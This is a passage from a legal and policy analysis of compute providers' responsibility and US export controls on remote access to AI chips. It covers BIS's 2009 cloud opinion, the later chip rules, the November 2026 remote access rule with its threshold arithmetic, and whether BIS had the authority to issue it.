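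This control also affects how much the provider contributes. A postman's part ends when he delivers the letter, whereas the provider supplies more computing every day the job runs. If the provider receives convincing evidence on day 20 of a 60-day run, it may be blameless for the first 20 days and still responsible for helping during the next 40.

When the training run ends, the weights may still be on the provider's storage. The provider can then block access to them, even if the customer has encrypted them. Blocking access is usually better than deleting the weights, since deletion could destroy evidence or an innocent customer's work. If the customer also serves the model from the provider's machines, suspending the account stops that use too.

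A provider that partners with an AI developer may have the right to continue the developer's work, as well as physical control of the computers. An ordinary landlord has no such right over a tenant's business. FTC staff note that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

The provider's control over the weights ends once the customer copies them out. For a file the size of Llama's, copying takes about 11 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection. If the provider limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits a second, it would take 18 hours, which might give the provider's staff time to respond to a warning. But the customer may have copied out a late checkpoint days earlier, which could be nearly as capable as the finished model.

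Once someone has the weights, closing the account no longer stops them from using the model. Two suitable servers are enough to run Llama 3.1 405B, so that person needs neither a large cluster nor the original provider.

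## How US export law came to license rented computing

A customer can copy finished weights in minutes, so a government that wants to keep a model out of another country has to act while the developer still needs someone else's chips. The United States has tried to do this through export control. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that renting out computing was not an export, which gave providers much of the treatment that the carriage analogy would support. Since November 2026 it has required licenses for some of these rentals.

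### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008, BIS received a letter with a question about how the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting dual-use goods, applied to cloud computing. The provider described in the letter could not see what program a customer was running.

In an advisory opinion the following January, BIS (2009) said the regulations did not cover the service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The machines stayed in place, so there was no export to license. Sending the customer controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the machines, would still be an export.

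The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS also concluded that the provider was not the exporter of whatever the customer computed, unless it was acting as the customer's agent. Under the regulations, an exporter must be in the United States and must act with the authority of a party that gets the main benefit of the transaction. A foreign customer who downloads its results gets the benefit but isn't in the United States. By that reasoning, if a foreign developer trained a model on a cluster in Virginia and downloaded the weights, there might be no exporter at all. This mattered little in 2009, when no rule restricted model weights.

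Under the opinion, rented computing was outside the regulations, with an exception for weapons. An American company needed a license for any service, including rented computing, that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Knowledge included being aware of a high probability that the service would do so, as it later did in the 2024 proposal on customer checks.

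The result looks a lot like the position of a telegraph company, which may serve people without investigating them but can be liable for what it knows. BIS reasoned differently, though, arguing that the regulations covered things sent to somebody and that the provider had sent nothing. It did not argue that a provider plays a minor part in its customers' work or has a duty to serve them. The opinion is therefore weak support for the carriage analogy, as is the FCC's lighter regulation of information services, because both describe the limits of one agency's rules.

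One passage of the opinion also applies poorly to a training cluster. Some American computers had been exported on the condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or remotely. So BIS was already restricting remote access to particular machines. It decided that the condition didn't apply to a cloud service in which a job might run on any of many machines and nobody could tell which one a given user was using. But when a developer reserves 10,000 chips for two months, the chips it uses can be identified. BIS warned that its answers depended on the facts in the letter, and that different facts might bring different obligations.

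BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended the same reasoning to programs that customers use online without downloading them. A foreign user sends data to the American server and gets processed data back, so BIS concluded that no software had been exported. This applied even to foreign governments using encryption software that a company would have needed a license to send them.

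### Chips that Chinese companies could rent but not buy

The 2009 opinion became much more important after 2022, when BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of such chips, according to an analysis of the later rule in The National Law Review (2026). The analysis attributes this partly to data centers built to rent computing to Chinese companies, and probably also to smuggling.

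In October 2023, BIS extended its license requirement to chips going to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. BIS did not specify in the rule whether a Malaysian data center that rented its chips to a Chinese company held them "for" that company. Over the next three years, the government tried several other ways to deal with such rentals.

#### Checking customers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring IaaS providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. This rule would have applied to the rental itself. It rested on the president's emergency economic powers rather than the export statute, so it didn't depend on anything crossing a border. The department did not finalize it.

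#### Controlling the weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required licenses worldwide for advanced chips, with exceptions for allies and small orders. It also added a control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they were trained with at least 10^26 operations.

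This was the closest US export law has come to accepting the argument about a lasting product. Under the 2009 opinion, computed results were the customer's responsibility. Under the new control, some results were themselves restricted goods, so a foreign customer that trained a large enough model in the United States could not freely download it. The control still used the amount of computation as a proxy for danger, and it exempted any model whose developer had published the weights, however capable the model was.

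In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the rule's control on model weights never had any practical effect. The November 2026 rule formally removed that control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

#### Asking what the model is for

BIS also issued guidance in May 2025 on how its older weapons controls applied to AI training. It warned that supplying chips, or an American's help, might require a license if the supplier knew that they would be used to train a model for a company from an arms-embargoed country and that the model was for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In effect, this applied the 2009 exception explicitly to training runs. The guidance also suggested, according to The National Law Review, that exporters look closely at data centers of more than 10 megawatts.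 A data center of that size could hold several thousand H100s.

Of all these measures, this one came closest to basing the license requirement on what a model would do. Suppliers could easily comply with it by accident, because a model's purpose is the fact they are least likely to know. A chip seller or data center with no evidence of a military purpose had no reason to apply for a license.

#### Attaching conditions to a sale

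In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on selling chips to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licenses. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. In return, BIS required the applicant to deal with remote access:

- The buyer must screen its customers, so that military, weapons and blacklisted users cannot use the chips from a distance.
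- The applicant must list the intended remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, any of eight places, including China and Russia.
- A buyer that rents out the chips must not pass on model weights trained on them to users the license doesn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- It must not give prohibited users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

The last two conditions extend from the chip to the training run and the resulting model. They revived a control on model weights eight months after BIS stopped enforcing the general one, but only for models trained on those chips. They cover a small translation model trained on a licensed H200 but not a far more capable model trained on other chips. The legal basis was also simpler, because the buyer wanted a physical shipment that BIS could refuse, so BIS could set terms.

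About a year after it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it would enforce license requirements for Chinese-headquartered companies' operations outside China. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centers to stop using chips they already had. Chinese companies could still try to rent computing from foreign data center owners.

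### The remote access rule

BIS announced the remote access rule on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) described it as bringing remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments. According to the announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that parts of the government disagreed about issuing it.

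The rule concerns companies (here called "restricted companies") that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A new section of the regulations, § 744.24, requires anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a license if they know the chips are going to a foreign data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. The threshold is equivalent to 758 Nvidia H100s. BIS decides applications case by case.

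Suppose a data center in Japan orders 2,000 H100s from an American server maker. It plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese bank and 300 to a game studio in Seoul owned by a Chinese company. Both customers are restricted companies, and their 800 chips exceed the threshold, so the server maker needs a license.

BIS expects the server maker to ask the data center for information about its customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS treats that as a red flag. Unless the server maker resolves it, BIS presumes that the server maker knew about the prohibited use.

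The operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between two buildings if they are "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. The link can be digital. The operator also can't rely on the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American parts. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that covered American components still count once they are part of a foreign-made machine.

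#### Changing the tenant

Now suppose the Japanese data center's first customers are all Japanese, and a year later the Chinese bank takes over 800 of the chips. Although no chip has moved, BIS regards a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, for which the data center itself needs a license. WilmerHale notes that this applies to whoever has the chips, even if they had nothing to do with importing them, and that a foreign data center run by an American company is not exempt. A seller that ships without a license has to warn the buyer about this in advance, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

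Data center operators already serving restricted companies above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days to get a license to continue.

#### Training on someone else's behalf

The rule covers access "to or for" a restricted company. Suppose a French laboratory that isn't restricted rents 1,000 of the Japanese data center's chips and uses them to train a model for a restricted Chinese manufacturer. WilmerHale and Jones Day both read the rule as requiring a license when an acceptable customer trains a model for a restricted company or supplies it with one.

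This requires the data center to find out about its customer's customer, as well as checking a name and an owner. Its billing and chip readings don't show who ordered the model, but under the remote access rule, being unable to find out counts against the supplier. In the Supreme Court case *Cox*, by contrast, Justice Sotomayor counted it in Cox's favor that the company did not know which person in a household was pirating music.

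The two positions can be reconciled, because it is reasonable to require more inquiry from a seller that can still delay a shipment. *Cox* was about making a company pay a billion dollars for wrongs other people had already committed. The remote access rule requires a seller to ask a question before shipping the goods, and to apply for a license if it gets no satisfactory answer.

#### The recommender exception

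The rule makes one exception based on what the customer's system does. No license is needed if the data center provides the computing only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Online shops and social media companies use such systems. The system must be designed and used only for this purpose. According to The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), a system that includes a generative model doesn't qualify.

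The word "exclusively" makes the exception difficult to enforce. A customer can use the same 2,000 chips to train a recommender for a shopping site one month and a language model the next. Measurements taken from outside the workload might show that the customer was training a model, but to learn what kind, the data center operator would probably have to trust the customer or get permission to inspect the workload.

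#### Data centers in the United States

The new control doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents the same chips in Virginia. Section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and The National Law Review concludes that chips installed in an American data center haven't been exported. The older weapons exception and sanctions still apply there. But the government never completed the 2024 proposal, which would have made American providers identify such a customer.

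One reason to treat data centers in the United States and abroad differently is that American agencies can use a court order to make a domestic data center cut off a customer, which is much harder to do abroad. This was part of Egan and Heim's argument for allowing rentals. It assumes, however, that someone in the United States has identified the customer.

### What the threshold buys

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 peaks at 989.5 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is

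$$989.5 \times 16 = 15{,}832$$

The chip is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which gives the same answer. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so it takes 758 chips to cross the threshold, which fit in 95 servers of eight chips each. With the faster B200, it takes 334 chips.

At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would need the following time to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold for systemic risk:

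$$\frac{10^{25}}{758 \times (9.895 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.4} \approx 3.33 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 386 \text{ days}$$

A cluster of this size would take about four years to repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run and more than ten to reach 10^26 FLOP. Doing everything in 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve these times, so nobody would choose such a cluster to train a frontier model.

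WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low". The earlier Diffusion Rule let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The two limits aren't quite comparable, because the earlier one covered what a customer could receive in a year and the new one covers what restricted companies can use at any time.

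A cluster just under the threshold could do as much computation in under three weeks as went into Covenant-72B, the largest published training run spread over the internet. It could also modify models that other developers have published, or run more than 40 copies of Llama 3.1 405B at once. A government that wants to limit another country's use of AI in general has reason to care about these uses, even if none of them is frontier training.

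The threshold also measures something different from the one that Egan and Heim proposed. They would count the total operations a customer performs. TPP is a speed, so it says nothing about how long the customer keeps the chips:

| Restricted company's rental abroad | Aggregate TPP | Total at 40% utilization | License under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for two years | 11.1 million | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | no |
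| 1,000 H100s for 30 days | 15.8 million | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | yes |

The customer that doesn't trigger the requirement does 17 times as much computing as the one that does. Counting chips would be a poor way to find the most powerful models, but it is a sensible compromise for an export rule, because a seller has to decide before delivery, when it knows how many chips there are but not how long anybody will use them.

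BIS also adds up all the computing power that restricted companies use at a data center. Ten Chinese startups using 80 H100s each would put the data center over the threshold, although each would need about ten years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

### Whether the rule supports a general duty

People who argue that compute providers should bear more responsibility than carriers can now cite a federal rule that requires some providers to check their customers and refuse those without a license. The rule shows that a government can regulate rented computing by controlling the hardware it runs on. It also weakens the claim that providers can't be expected to know their customers, at least for companies that sell or operate large numbers of American chips abroad.

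But the rule depends on where the chips are and who benefits from them. It would pick out different customers from a rule aimed at dangerous models:

| Training job | Remote access rule | A rule aimed at dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten Chinese startups in Japan train small models on 80 H100s each | license | probably no interest |
| A Chinese company trains a frontier model on 10,000 H100s in Virginia | outside the new control | strong interest |
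| A British developer trains a frontier model for itself on 10,000 H100s in Norway | no license under § 744.24 | strong interest |
| An American developer trains a model to break into banks, in Texas | outside the rule | strong interest |

The government restricts chips partly because it expects some countries to use AI for military purposes, so the customer's nationality is a rough sign of risk, as is the amount of computation. But nationality doesn't help with the last two rows. If an American developer's model helps an amateur make a poison, people can be harmed even though no embargoed country was involved.

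Supporters of the carriage analogy can also accept much of this rule. Companies that carry goods have never been exempt from export law. A shipping line that knowingly transports an unlicensed cargo breaks that law, but no one considers it responsible for everything else its customers do. Similarly, a data center that needs a license before serving a Chinese bank could still be treated as a carrier if the bank's model later injured someone.

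Their objection about over-refusal deserves more attention here, because an operator that can't work out who ultimately owns a customer may turn the customer away rather than risk its supply of chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to restricted companies from the rest, which would cost money but keep some of those customers. Operators may refuse smaller companies that come from Hong Kong or have a few Chinese investors. It is too early to know how often this will happen.

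The rule supports the researchers' methods better than their aims. It requires the supplier to ask before delivery, applies to the real owner behind a shell company, covers work done for somebody else, and gives no advantage for refusing to answer. A scheme for frontier developers of every nationality could use all of these methods, but Congress or an agency would have to supply a reason for regulating those developers that doesn't rest on keeping American technology from an adversary.

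### Whether BIS had the power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items". BIS had reasoned in 2009 that a provider of computing sends no item to the user. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to expand the agency's authority, because it regulates both the chips and a service that foreign companies provide abroad.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access through cloud computing. The bill had some support in both parties but has not become law. WilmerHale infers from BIS's support that the agency thought it needed the new power. That support is fair but not conclusive evidence, since agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

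BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the rule's text, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays the quotation from TechCrunch. That description is more convincing for some parts of the rule than for others.

BIS's legal authority is clearest for new shipments. A chip sent from California to Japan is plainly an export, and BIS has long required licenses for goods based on what the buyer will do with them. Considering whether a Chinese company will use the chip remotely is a modest extension of that practice.

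The change of tenant is a harder case. The regulations already define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's end use, so BIS did not invent the idea for this rule. If a factory abroad switches an American machine from making car parts to making missile parts, few people would dispute that its use has changed. But a machine in a data center may do the same kind of calculation for a new customer as it did for the old one. A court would have to decide whether a new customer is a new use. If it ruled that a new customer is not a new use, operators could rent chips they already own to anyone, subject to the weapons exception and sanctions.

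The 90-day deadline for existing services looks even weaker, because there may be no new shipment and no change of use. According to WilmerHale, the rule doesn't specify which prohibition the required license would lift. Operators that don't get one "face future export restrictions", in the words Morrison Foerster quotes. This sounds more like a warning that BIS will block their next order of chips than a claim that the current service is illegal. An operator that needs new chips every year or two may comply anyway.

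#### The claim about 2023

BIS also says some of these rentals have been illegal since October 2023. On its reading, chips are exported "for" a restricted company if that company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing. It says companies that broke this requirement should report themselves.

The National Law Review is sarcastic about this, and Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about past deployments contestable. The words "for an entity" can have the meaning BIS gives them, as in the case of a data center built entirely for one Chinese customer. But the 2023 rule contained no 50% test, and the 2009 opinion, which BIS had reaffirmed, said that the service was outside the regulations. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that before the new rule, export controls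 did not bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access. Punishing a company for relying on the agency's own published advice would be hard to defend, whatever BIS may do about future rentals.

The same article concludes that the new rule narrows the 2009 position. Renting out ordinary servers is still not an export in itself, nor is renting a training cluster to a customer with no connection to a restricted company.

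A legal challenge to the rule would be complicated, because the 2018 statute exempts BIS from much of the ordinary law on making and reviewing regulations. A court might first consider whether the rule is lawful when BIS tries to penalize an operator. The operator could then argue that a service isn't an item, as BIS itself wrote in 2009.

BIS is accepting public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers as the main subjects for companies to raise. Existing operators have until February 17 to get their licenses, so they will probably have to apply, or drop their customers, before BIS responds to the comments.
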